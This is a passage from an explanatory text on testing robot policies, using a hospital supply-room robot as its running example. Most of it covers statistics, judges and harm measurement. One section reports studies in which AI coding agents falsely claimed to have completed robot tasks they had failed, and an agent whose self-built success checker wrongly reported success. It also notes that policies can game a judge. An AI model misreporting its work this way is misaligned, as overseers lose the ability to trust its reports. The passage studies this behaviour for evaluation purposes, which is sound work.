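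Atreya and colleagues let the evaluators choose any task and scene, as long as the two runs in each pair matched. The ranking method also estimates how difficult the tasks are, since a task that is trivial for both policies reveals little about either. To check the ranking, the team ran every policy on every task. RoboArena's ranking came closer to the resulting order than conventional testing did with the same number of episodes. But the method only ranks policies, and the evaluators decide for themselves what makes one attempt better than another, so the hospital could use it to choose between the two versions but not to support the 90% claim.

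In the supply room, someone outside the trial could load the versions under code names, so the operator's screen shows only a run number. An operator who doesn't know which version is running can't favour one by setting the box a little closer or judging unclear results leniently. The nurses shouldn't know either, because they might step further back from a version they distrust.

Blinding can fail if the versions move differently. After an hour, the observer may recognise the one that jerks before each grasp. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, a note on the *ArmnetBench* recordings, warn that a viewer may infer the policy from the images alone, because the conditions varied between policies. The length of a recording also reveals the original verdict, because successful runs end at completion while failed ones continue until the operator stops them. A second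 scorer should therefore get clips cut by the same rule for every run. The hospital can test the blinding by asking the observer to guess the version after each fetch. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding isn't working.

### Stopping, helping and recording

The observer needs *abort rules*, which state when to stop a run. In the supply room, the observer might press the button when the gripper heads towards a person or when the arm keeps pushing against the shelf for more than a second. A separate rule could suspend the whole trial after any contact with a person. Clear rules prevent the observer from tolerating more from one version than from another. Every run that starts should stay in the results, with stopped runs counted as failures. Otherwise the testers could improve a dangerous version's score by stopping its worst runs.

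They should also log every time someone helps the robot. If a nurse slides a trolley out of its way, the fetch no longer shows that the robot can do the task alone. As nurses get used to the robot, they may help it without thinking, which would raise the success rate even though the policy hasn't changed.

The log should also include the time the robot spends waiting for help. Each of AutoEval's three interventions took about a minute of work. But Zhou and colleagues estimate that if people took 30 minutes to respond during the day and eight hours at night, the robot would be available for about 19 hours out of 24. A supply-room robot that gets stuck at 2 a.m. could also wait hours for help.

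Finally, the testers should save enough information about each fetch to diagnose failures: the software version, a photograph of the shelf at the start, the camera images, the commands, the measured joint positions and forces, and the time of every stop or intervention, including those by the safety controller. If the robot misses a box, the engineers can then check whether the camera had moved, the policy aimed badly or the arm failed to follow its command.

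Good records also help when someone finds a mistake later. After its trials, the TRI team discovered that a programming error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so the team trained a corrected policy and compared it with the faulty one in a smaller set of simulations. The two performed similarly under normal conditions, but the corrected policy did better under unfamiliar ones.

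### Who decides whether a fetch succeeded

Human scorers make mistakes, but they make fewer when the questions are well designed. At Toyota, a separate group checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical rollouts. They disagreed with the original scorer about success in 2.31% of cases, or roughly 17 rollouts, and about individual questions in 6.25%. Agreement was much better than in the ice-pouring example, probably because most of the questions had plain yes-or-no answers.

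Automatic judging is appealing because live trials can last for weeks, and it can work well when the task is narrow. For AutoEval, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on about 1,000 images per task to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" Across six policies and five tasks, AutoEval's scores had an average correlation of 0.94 with those from human-run trials.

Judges are much less reliable when they have to assess many different robots and tasks. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 judges based on vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. Six were general-purpose models, two had extra training for robot work, and five were purpose-built failure detectors. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of real successes that a judge accepts and the share of real failures that it rejects. The best judge, a general-purpose model,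 reached the balanced accuracy of 0.77 mentioned earlier, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on close contact between parts.

Ordinary accuracy can mislead when most of the recordings in a test set are failures. One specialised judge, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a set in which 79.7% of the recordings were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave RoboFAC-7B 30 successes and 30 failures, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

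An inaccurate judge also makes policies look more alike. Let s be the share of real successes that the judge accepts and f the share of real failures that it accepts. If a policy's true success rate is p, the judge will report a rate of

q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

The measured difference between two policies is therefore the real difference multiplied by s − f, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both. Balanced accuracy is B = (s + 1 − f)/2, so s − f = 2B − 1. With a balanced accuracy of 0.77, a real difference of 20 percentage points is measured as about 11. At 0.60 it is measured as 4, and the hospital would need a very large trial to detect it.

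### Why judges accept failures

Judges often err towards reporting success. Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed some of the mistakes, mostly those of one model, and found that it tended to assume success and require proof of failure. In one case of failed stacking, its reasoning ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another, an apple had fallen before it reached the bowl, but the model reported that it was inside. It also reported that a bolt was inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and given it half a turn. The researchers call this an informal inspection, so it can't show how common each kind of error is. Some judges, such as RoboFAC-7B, also err towards reporting failure.

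The visible difference between success and failure is often tiny. An image of a gripper holding a box may differ by only a few dozen pixels from one of a gripper that has closed just beside it. When the team cropped the recordings to the part that mattered, the best judge's balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 others wrong.

An agent's plan assumes that each step will succeed, which can also bias how the agent judges its own work. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents that operate robots. Claude Code claimed to have finished the task in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so the agents had evidence of their failure in most of these cases.

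*FEIJOA* (2026) found something similar with an agent controlling Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The researchers replayed 20 failed steps and checked whether the agent would mark them as done. It did so nine times when it had only a status message, six times when it had pictures from before and after the step, and twice when it also had the verdict of a separate checker. This probably overstates how much the checker helps, because the researchers found the 20 failures by reviewing cases it had flagged, so the sample could not include failures it had missed.

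False successes also go uncorrected for longer than false failures. If the supply-room robot wrongly decides that it has dropped a box, it looks again and may discover the mistake, but if it wrongly decides that the box is in the tote, it drives away. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that teach themselves robot skills, reports an extreme case. One agent built its own success checker and calibrated it on 16 episodes. Only three of these were failures, and nothing had moved in any of the three, so the checker may have learned to detect little more than movement. It later reported success in 699 rollouts and was wrong in 91% of them. Because the agent stopped whenever the checker reported success, 637 rollouts ended without another attempt at a grasp. The agent finished with a success rate of 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs without that checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

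Some judges do much better in their developers' own tests. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that its checker detected around 90–100% of failures. But the researchers caused the disturbances themselves, and staged failures may be easier to spot than a box that slips by a centimetre. Navasardyan and colleagues found that a judge called Guardian had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and 0.74 on two collections from its developers, but averaged about 0.60 on the others. A vendor's own figure is therefore weak evidence of how well its judge will work in the supply room.

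### Correcting the judge with a human-scored sample

The hospital can still use an inaccurate judge if a person checks a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose the judge watches 400 real fetches and accepts 320, or 80%. A person then scores 50 fetches drawn at random from those the judge accepted and 50 from those it rejected, without seeing the verdicts. Of the accepted ones, 42 really succeeded (84%). Of the rejected ones, 5 did (10%). The corrected success rate is

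0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.69

The robot succeeds about 69% of the time, roughly 11 points below the judge's figure of 80%. Most of the corrected figure's margin of error comes from the accepted fetches, because they far outnumber the rejected ones. If the person has time for more checks, most of them would be better used on accepted fetches.

Reviewing only the reported failures can make the estimated success rate less accurate, though engineers naturally want to review these to find out what went wrong. If they reviewed all 80 rejected fetches and none of the accepted ones, they would find about eight successes wrongly marked as failures. Correcting these would raise the estimate to 82%, further from the true rate. In the *SEAR* example, checking ten of the reported successes would probably have shown that nine were false.

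The sample has to cover each version separately. For example, the older version might fail by dropping boxes on the floor, and the newer one by leaving them balanced on the rim of the tote. A judge that counts a box on the rim as delivered will then overstate the newer version's success rate, and a correction based on the older version won't fix that error. The testers also need a fresh sample if someone moves the judge's camera.

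Simple sensors may be better than a sophisticated judge for some of these checks. A barcode reader above the tote can identify the item, and a scale underneath can confirm that it has arrived. Neither can detect a leaking bag, so a person would still have to check some deliveries.

The vendor's access to the judge during development also matters, because a policy tuned against a particular judge may learn to produce pictures that the judge accepts. For the systems they survey, Li and colleagues record whether an agent can inspect or query its judge, and the hospital should ask the vendor the same question.

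### Scoring harm separately

A robot can complete its task and still behave dangerously. Suppose the supply-room robot delivers a bag of saline in 80 seconds, but on the way its arm swings past a nurse's face at full speed and she has to jerk her head back. The fetch still meets every rule for success, because the right item is in the tote, undamaged and on time, and nobody helped the robot.

Many scoring systems would miss dangerous behavior. AutoEval scores the final state of a run, so it can't distinguish a drawer the robot closed gently from one it slammed. The three labels in *ArmnetBench* describe how well the robot achieved the goal, with no separate label for harm.

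AutoEval's success rates also leave out runs in which the arm hits something so hard that a motor fails. The system restarts the motor and repeats the trial. Suppose a policy succeeds in 30 of 50 runs, fails in 10 and causes a motor failure in the other 10. Its success rate is 75% without the motor failures, but 60% if every run counts. AutoEval's reports do list the motor restarts. Leaving those runs out of the success rate is defensible when researchers want to compare policies on an arm with fragile motors, but in a hospital the ten collisions might be the most important result of the trial.

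Suppose the newer version completes 182 of 200 fetches, and the log contains seven harm events, six of them during successful fetches. The 91% success rate would satisfy the hospital's claim, but engineers who reviewed only the 18 failures would see only one of the harm events. Combining success and harm into a single score doesn't solve this problem.

Some researchers already score harm separately, as in the pancake trials and in Alt's and Grover's tests of language models. Li and colleagues' survey covers safety beyond task success as a separate topic and lists SafeVLA-Bench under it.

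The supply-room testers should measure harm with sensors where they can. On each fetch, they can record the smallest distance to a person, the robot's speed at that moment and the highest contact force. If the newer version regularly passes within 15 cm of people and the older one keeps 60 cm away, the hospital can learn this in a few days, long before either version is likely to injure anyone.

Different people should preferably score harm and success, since a quick delivery may make a near miss seem less serious. The hospital should set a limit on harm events before the trial begins. If the newer version exceeds that limit, it fails the trial even if it completes every fetch.

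## How many trials support which claim

Suppose the newer version of the supply-room policy succeeds in 18 of 20 staged fetches and the older one in 15 of 20. The two versions could still be equally good, because with only 20 fetches each, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily arise by chance. This result alone is therefore weak grounds for the hospital to choose the newer version.

### The range around a success rate

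A *confidence interval* is a range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If testers calculated 95% intervals for many trials, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 18 successes in 20 attempts, that gives 77% to 103%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. This problem often occurs in small trials of good robots.

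The *Wilson interval* avoids it by calculating the standard error from each candidate true rate p instead of from the observed rate p̂. It includes every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√[p(1 − p)/n]

where n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives the two ends of the range:

{p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²)]} / (1 + z²/n)

If the newer version succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is (0.9 + 0.096 ± 0.163)/1.192, or about 70% to 97%. If the older version succeeds in 15 of 20, the interval is about 53% to 89%. The intervals overlap, so the newer version's true rate could be 75% and the older one's 85%.

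Overlap is only a rough guide, because the intervals for two versions can overlap even when the difference between them is probably real. If one version succeeds in 74 of 100 fetches and the other in 60, the intervals run from 65% to 82% and from 50% to 69%. Yet two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large only about 4% of the time. With 18 and 15 successes in 20 fetches each, they would produce such a gap about 30% of the time. Testers comparing two versions should therefore test the difference directly.

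Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many trials. A margin of ten percentage points either way takes about 100 trials. In *PhAIL*, a benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects between bins, Arkhangelskiy (2026) calculates that a margin of five points takes about 380. Most researchers run far fewer. In Arkhangelskiy's survey of 13 papers on robot policies, 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals or paired tests.

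The hospital's main claim was that the newer version succeeds in at least 90% of requests. A result of 182 successes out of 200, or 91%, is not enough to support this, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 94%. The robot would need at least 189 successes out of 200 to push the lower end above 90%.

### Running both versions on the same layouts

In the staged part of the hospital's trial, both versions attempt the same 60 layouts, so neither can get an easier set by luck. Here is a possible result:

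| | Older version succeeds | Older version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version succeeds | 38 | 10 |
| Newer version fails | 2 | 10 |

The newer version succeeded 48 times and the older one 40 times. If each version had been tested on a separate set of layouts, two equally good versions would differ by eight or more successes about 12% of the time. But both were tested on the same layouts, and the 48 layouts where they had the same outcome don't help show which is better. On the other 12, only one version succeeded, and ten times it was the newer one. Two equally good versions would each have an even chance of being the one that succeeded, and they would split the 12 layouts 10 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, only about 4% of the time.

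The benefit depends on how closely the outcomes go together. If σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two versions' outcomes and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the average difference over n pairs is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n

In the example, ρ is about 0.53, so pairing roughly halves the variance. If ρ were zero, pairing would gain nothing.

Detecting small differences takes many trials, even with pairing. Arkhangelskiy calculates that testers would need 600 to 1,500 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The benchmark therefore also records how long each success takes. Its test compares two policies by plotting the share of operations each has completed over time and measuring the largest gap between the curves. This uses more information than a count of successes within 30 seconds.

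In three comparisons between policies that performed similarly, counting successes within 30 or 60 seconds never gave an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with 30 episodes per policy and object. The test on the curves reached 80% in two of the three, with 25 episodes in one and 30 in the other. Arkhangelskiy estimated these chances by repeatedly sampling from about 35 recorded episodes per policy and object. This method treats any accidental difference in those recordings as real, which may make the test on the curves look better than it is.

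The test can also find that two policies differ without showing which is better. One policy may finish easy operations sooner while the other completes more overall. On the same data, one policy ranked first for success within 30 seconds, another for speed relative to a person, and a third for how often it beat the person's time. The hospital should therefore decide before the trial whether it cares more about speed or completed deliveries.

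### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

If the newer version wins almost every pair, running all 60 layouts wastes robot time. But testers can't simply stop when the score looks good. Suppose they plan 100 pairs, run an ordinary significance test after every five, and stop as soon as it reports a difference at the 5% level. They would then declare a winner between two equally good versions about 25% of the time instead of 5%, because each extra test is another chance to stop on a lead that arose by luck and might have shrunk with more trials.

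Adding trials to an inconclusive result and running the same test again raises the risk of declaring the wrong winner. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that lets testers check results repeatedly as trials accumulate. The testers first choose a maximum number of trials and the overall risk they will accept. STEP spreads this risk over the planned trials. It then calculates how likely equally good policies would be to reach each possible score after each pair of runs. The testers can stop early and declare a winner only at scores that fit within the risk available so far.

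A simplified version for the hospital might spread a 5% risk over 50 pairs, adding 0.1% with each pair and reaching 0.4% by the fourth. If the versions are equally good, the newer one succeeds while the older one fails in at most a quarter of pairs. The chance of four such pairs in a row is therefore at most 1 in 256, or 0.39%. A score of 4 to 0 could end the trial after the fourth pair, but 3 to 0 after the third could not, because its probability can be as high as 1.6% and only 0.3% is available by then. Later, a smaller lead relative to the number of runs is enough.

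Snyder and colleagues applied STEP and two older sequential methods to results from physical robots. In one comparison, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. The three methods needed only 17 to 23 of those trials per version to show which was better. In another comparison, two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and none of the methods could show which was better. Snyder and colleagues estimate that if those were the true success rates, a test would have to allow up to about 500 trials per policy to give a reliable answer.

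STEP's main advantage over the older methods is in harder comparisons. Across three simulated tasks, it needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than the 554 and 578 the others needed. On easy comparisons the methods differed little, and STEP sometimes needed slightly more trials. One of the older methods doesn't require setting a maximum number of trials, which is useful if the hospital can't say in advance how long testing can run.

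A trial that reaches its limit without a winner does not show that the versions are equally good. The hospital could reasonably choose between them on price or harm events, but the vendor shouldn't report the result as "no difference".

### Ranking several versions

Seven policies give 21 pairs to compare. If testers accept a 5% risk of error on each pair, the chance of at least one mistake in the ranking can be much higher than 5%. The traditional remedy is to set an overall risk and divide it equally among the pairs. If the overall risk is 10%, each pair gets about 0.5%, so every comparison needs more trials.

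*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reassigns the risk from pairs of policies that the test has already settled to the remaining pairs. Suppose there are three policies and a total risk of 9%, so each of the three pairs starts with 3%. Once the test settles one pair, the other two can have 4.5% each. When it settles another, the last pair gets the full 9%. The method also chooses which policy to run next, so testers don't keep running one whose place in the ranking is already clear.

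On recorded results for four policies from RoboArena, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as the equal division of risk. In tests with artificial data, it needed 8% fewer trials for five policies and 37% fewer for ten. Testers can also give the method an early guess at the ranking, for example from simulation. A bad guess wastes trials but doesn't raise the risk of a wrong ranking beyond the chosen limit. In a towel-folding comparison, a good guess only reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

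AnyRank can leave policies tied. After 5,106 RoboArena trials, it could establish only that the top five policies were better than the sixth, and that the seventh was worst. RoboArena's own method ranked every policy at both 2,450 and 5,106 trials, but the second and third policies swapped places between the two rankings, as did the fourth and fifth. Badithela and colleagues treat such changes as errors. The two methods may disagree partly because RoboArena ranks policies by which attempt the evaluators preferred, while AnyRank used their scores for progress. But that difference can't explain the swaps within RoboArena's own ranking, and a buyer who used that ranking to choose between the second and third policies would have been relying on noise.

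### When no harm has happened yet

Success rates are easy to estimate compared with rates of rare harm. If a robot causes harm in a fraction p of fetches, its chance of completing n independent fetches without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound after a clean trial, testers look for the harm rate at which such a trial would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

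For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the *rule of three*:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean fetches, the hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about 1%. At 50 fetches a day, a rate of 1% would mean a harm event every other day. Lower limits take much longer to establish:

| Upper limit on the harm rate | Clean fetches needed | Time at 50 fetches a day |
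|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 20 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 164 years |

These figures assume that no harm event occurs. After one, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 474 fetches to show a rate below 1%.

A clean trial is weak evidence of safety if the vendor kept repeating the trial until one came out clean. A robot that causes harm on 1% of fetches has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-fetch trial. If the vendor runs the trial up to ten times, making changes in between that don't fix the fault, the chance of at least one clean trial is about 40%. The hospital should ask for the results of every trial, including those the vendor abandoned.

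*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

Measuring the death rate takes far more driving, because the precision depends on the number of deaths observed. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far, and longer if they were safer than human drivers. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles could be informative. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers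 can't use test driving before release to establish safety in terms of deaths.

### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the very low failure rates required of software in aircraft and similar systems. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered targets such as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand.

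Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program does not avoid the need for long testing. The system would then fail only if the versions failed together. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour would be one in ten billion. But independence can't be assumed, since different teams may find the same parts of a problem difficult, and testing for it would take about as long as testing the complete system.

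Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how much future reliability can be predicted from a period without failure. Suppose an engineer has no prior view about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, the chance that the system will run another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). The engineer should therefore expect only an even chance that the next t hours will pass without failure. To be 99% sure that the next 1,000 hours will, the engineer would need to have seen 99,000 hours without failure.

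An engineer with good reason to trust the design can start with more confidence. But if the target failure rate is extremely low, most of the final confidence has to come from that prior trust, because the test adds so little. Both papers claim only that testing can't demonstrate such reliability, not that software can't achieve it. The supply-room robot may not need a rate near one failure per billion hours, but a limit of one injury in a million fetches would already be similarly hard to demonstrate by testing.

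### What driverless fleets have shown

Large fleets can collect evidence that no single trial could. In January 2023, Waymo's cars passed one million miles on public roads with nobody behind the wheel, according to the company's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). A million miles is still too few to show much about injury rates. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a car with that rate would have about a 46% chance of driving a million miles without a reported injury.

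By January 2025 the fleet had driven 56.7 million such miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reported that year that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Comparing deaths would take several times as many miles. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, the distance driven so far would produce about 0.6 deaths, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have had none.

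Fleet results depend on the human crash rate used for comparison. The national average includes motorways, country roads and old cars, whereas robotaxis have mostly worked in cities. Police reports also miss some minor crashes that a driverless car's sensors record. Using drivers in the same cities as the comparison and adjusting for unreported crashes helps, but both require judgement, and here the company made the comparison itself.

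An average can also hide a danger to particular people. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Phil Koopman (2025) argues that safety involves more than the overall failure rate, and mentions risk transfer and negligent driving. For example, a fleet could reduce injuries overall while injuring more cyclists. Likewise, the supply-room robot might prevent back injuries among nurses but bump into cleaners who work at night.

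The vendor could combine records from its customers in the same way. Fifty hospitals making 50 requests a day would produce 30,000 fetches in 12 days, enough to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 if none caused harm. But the hospitals have different rooms, and someone has to watch or record the fetches well enough to notice harm.

### What the calculations assume

All these formulas treat the trials as independent, but fetches on the same morning share the same light, stock and warm motors, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In *PhAIL*, one episode contains many attempts to move an object, which share a starting arrangement and camera view. Treating each attempt as independent would make the margins of error too narrow, so Arkhangelskiy calculates them with whole episodes as the unit.

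A rough correction divides the number of fetches by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of fetches in a group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. If the hospital's 200 fetches took place over ten days, 20 a day (m = 20), and ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 200 fetches give about as much information as 69 independent ones. The interval around 91% then widens from 86–94% to about 82–96%.

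The effect can be worse for rare harm. If low winter sun blinds the robot's cameras all day, 300 clean fetches over ten days count as only ten trials for this problem. The 95% upper bound on the share of bad days is about 26%, not the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. Spreading the same 300 fetches over 60 days would give a much better chance of including a bad day. Alternating the versions protects a comparison from this kind of drift, but doesn't show how either version handles conditions that never occurred during the trials.

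The trials also have to resemble actual use. Snyder and colleagues tested a spill-cleaning policy with a towel and mug like those in its training data, and again with a different towel and a taller mug. It succeeded in 80% of trials with the familiar objects and 28% with the others. Users could not have predicted this drop from a confidence interval around the 80%. In *PhAIL*, moving the camera and the tote relative to each other changed one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

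If the hospital knows how often each condition occurs, it can weight the results by those frequencies. A robot that succeeds in 95% of daytime fetches and 60% of night-time ones has an overall success rate of 88% if a fifth of requests come at night. A trial held entirely during the day would support a claim of 95% for daytime fetches only, because weighting can't account for conditions that nobody tested.

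Finally, the formulas assume that the robot stays the same. The two towel-folding policies that scored 56% and 92% came from the same training run, and the better one had trained for longer. An update can make a large difference, in either direction. If the vendor updates the supply-room policy after every 100 fetches, only 100 of 300 clean fetches test the current version, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. The vendor can argue that the earlier results still count because an update changed only the screen, but it has to show what changed in the software. Driverless fleets face the same problem, since their software changes as the miles build up.

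Wear changes a robot even when nobody updates it. A gripper pad that works for 300 fetches may start to slip after 3,000, so a short trial of a new machine can't support a claim about its second year.

### Adding simulated runs to a few real ones

Simulation can reduce the number of real fetches a little, provided that testers measure and correct its errors. In *SureSim*, a method that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, testers run the policy on many simulated layouts. They also run it on a smaller random set of layouts both in simulation and on the physical robot. In its simpler form, the estimate of the real success rate is

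μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The first term is the average score f over N simulated runs. The second is the average difference between the real score Y and the simulated score f over n paired runs. If the simulated scores are too high on average, this difference is negative and lowers the estimate.

The software succeeded in 96% of the 500 simulated fetches. Suppose the vendor copies another 60 randomly chosen layouts on the real shelves, and the software succeeds on 57 of them in simulation and 48 in reality. The average difference is (48 − 57)/60 = −0.15, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 0.96 − 0.15 = 0.81. The real fetches alone give almost the same figure, 48/60 = 0.80, so any benefit from the correction comes from a smaller margin of error.

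Whether the simulator helps depends on which layouts failed. If the three that failed in simulation were among the 12 that failed in reality, the margin of error is about 9.2 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for the real fetches alone. The combined result is then as precise as one from about 73 real fetches. But if the real robot succeeded on all three of those layouts, the margin grows to about 12.2 points. The totals and the estimate are the same in both cases, but in the second the vendor would get a more precise estimate from the real fetches alone.

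With plenty of simulated runs, the method helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real scores themselves. In terms of the correlation ρ between paired scores, the condition is

ρ > σ_f/(2σ_Y)

where σ_f and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the simulated and real scores. In the example, ρ has to exceed about 0.27. It is 0.46 if the simulated failures match real ones and negative if they don't. This correlation is across layouts for one policy, so a simulator that ranks different policies well may still fail the test.

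Badithela and colleagues tested the method on an arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, with 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given interval width by just over 25%. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%. Without one difficult starting position, the second policy's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulator had apparently predicted the effect of that position well, but not which objects would cause trouble elsewhere.

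Extra simulated runs stop helping once most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired differences. For the second policy, the benefit levelled off after about 500 simulated runs. The guarantee also requires the simulated and real layouts to come from the same range of conditions. The researchers could only approximate this because the additional simulated objects came from a different collection. The hospital can meet this requirement more easily by drawing all the layouts at random from one list and then randomly choosing some of them for real fetches.

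SureSim does little to help estimate the rate of rare harm. Suppose the supply-room robot touches nobody in 100,000 simulated fetches and 60 paired real ones. The simulated runs can't rule out kinds of contact that the simulator doesn't model, and the 60 real fetches give an upper bound of about 5% on the real harm rate.

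## Behaviour tests against code review

Before the hospital decides about the robot, it can pay engineers to supervise more fetches or to examine the software. Some researchers argue that what a robot does when it runs should count for more than anything a reviewer finds in its code. Applied to live trials, the argument has four premises:

1. What matters to the hospital is what the robot does in the supply room.
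2. That depends on contact, sensing, timing and people, and the code contains none of these.
3. Nobody can read a learned policy's weights to find out how it will behave.
4. A check against a specification misses any mistake in the specification.

If all four are true, a trial in the supply room should count for more than a review of the code.

Li and colleagues come close to this position in their survey of robot programs written by language models. They hold that successful compilation is useful, but that someone has to run the program to establish whether it works. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, cite earlier research on industrial robots for the principle that "acceptance must be based on system behavior, not only on program structure". But both groups accept running the program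 in a simulator, and moving from there to a live trial needs separate evidence.

### What the text of a program leaves out

Programmable logic controllers are the computers that run factory equipment. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write controller programs for 65 sections of industrial plants, using their own method and three older ones. They gave each program a text score and a behaviour score. The text score is the share of expected features, such as particular calls and constants, that appear in the source code. For the behaviour score, they ran the program and a reference program on live controller software with the same inputs and measured how often the outputs matched. The table gives averages over seven language models.

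| Method | Programs that built | Text score | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 58.7% | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 81.5% | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 71.2% | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 89.4% | 81.6 | 52.2 |

The three older methods score within four points of one another on text, but LLM4PLC, which has the best text score of the three, has the worst behaviour score. This is partly because its programs built least often, and a program that doesn't build gets zero for behaviour but can still score well on text. Among programs that built, the older methods average about 38 to 43 points for behaviour and SemaPLC about 58. Compiling the programs without running them would therefore have revealed most of the difference among the older methods. But the programs that did build still often gave the wrong outputs.

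The text score is also a poor substitute for a careful reviewer. In one task, a sensor fault should set a value to 2500 and low flow should set it to 500, with the fault taking priority. The Agents4PLC program compiled, but a later line overwrote the fault value whenever the flow was also low. Tu and colleagues found that mistake by reading the source. The SemaPLC agent's draft used 2500 in both cases, which the agent discovered when it forced low flow on the running controller. People can find behavioural errors by reading ordinary code, but they have to look at the right line and think of the right case.

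Zhou and colleagues had a language model write programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots, and ran them in ABB's simulator. In one task, a suction gripper moved boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. For boxes 200 mm tall, the program used a release height suited to boxes 100 mm tall. The program passed the checks on its text, and the arm could reach every target. In the simulator, though, the suction cup was 60 mm below the top of the taller box at release, and the box didn't come off. On a physical robot, the arm would probably have tried to push the box into the pallet.

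An engineer could have found that fault by comparing two heights. A fault in another task would have been much harder to find by reading the code. The robot had to build a pyramid of 14 of the taller boxes on a different pallet. Two attempts failed because some positions were out of reach. On the third, the arm placed six boxes and then stopped because a wrist joint had gone out of range. The box positions, the arm's geometry and its posture after repeated cycles had together caused the fault. Adding a move that brought the joint back near zero solved the problem.

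These are only a few cases, and code review was useful in the same project. The team reviewed ten programs before simulation and flagged four, for reasons including missing tools, unsafe motions and excessive speed. A robot moving too fast might still have put every box in the right place, so a test that counted only placements could have missed the danger.

### Clean code and failed policies

A reviewer can't search a neural network for the line of code that slows the arm near a box. Researchers can prove some properties of small networks, but only properties they can state precisely, and it is very hard to express "a nurse's hand is in the way" as a formula about millions of pixels.

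Engineers can still read the code that trained the policy. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, had language models write complete training set-ups for simulated robots. The code defines what the robot observes, which actions it can take, what earns a reward and when an attempt ends. A learning algorithm then uses it to train a policy.

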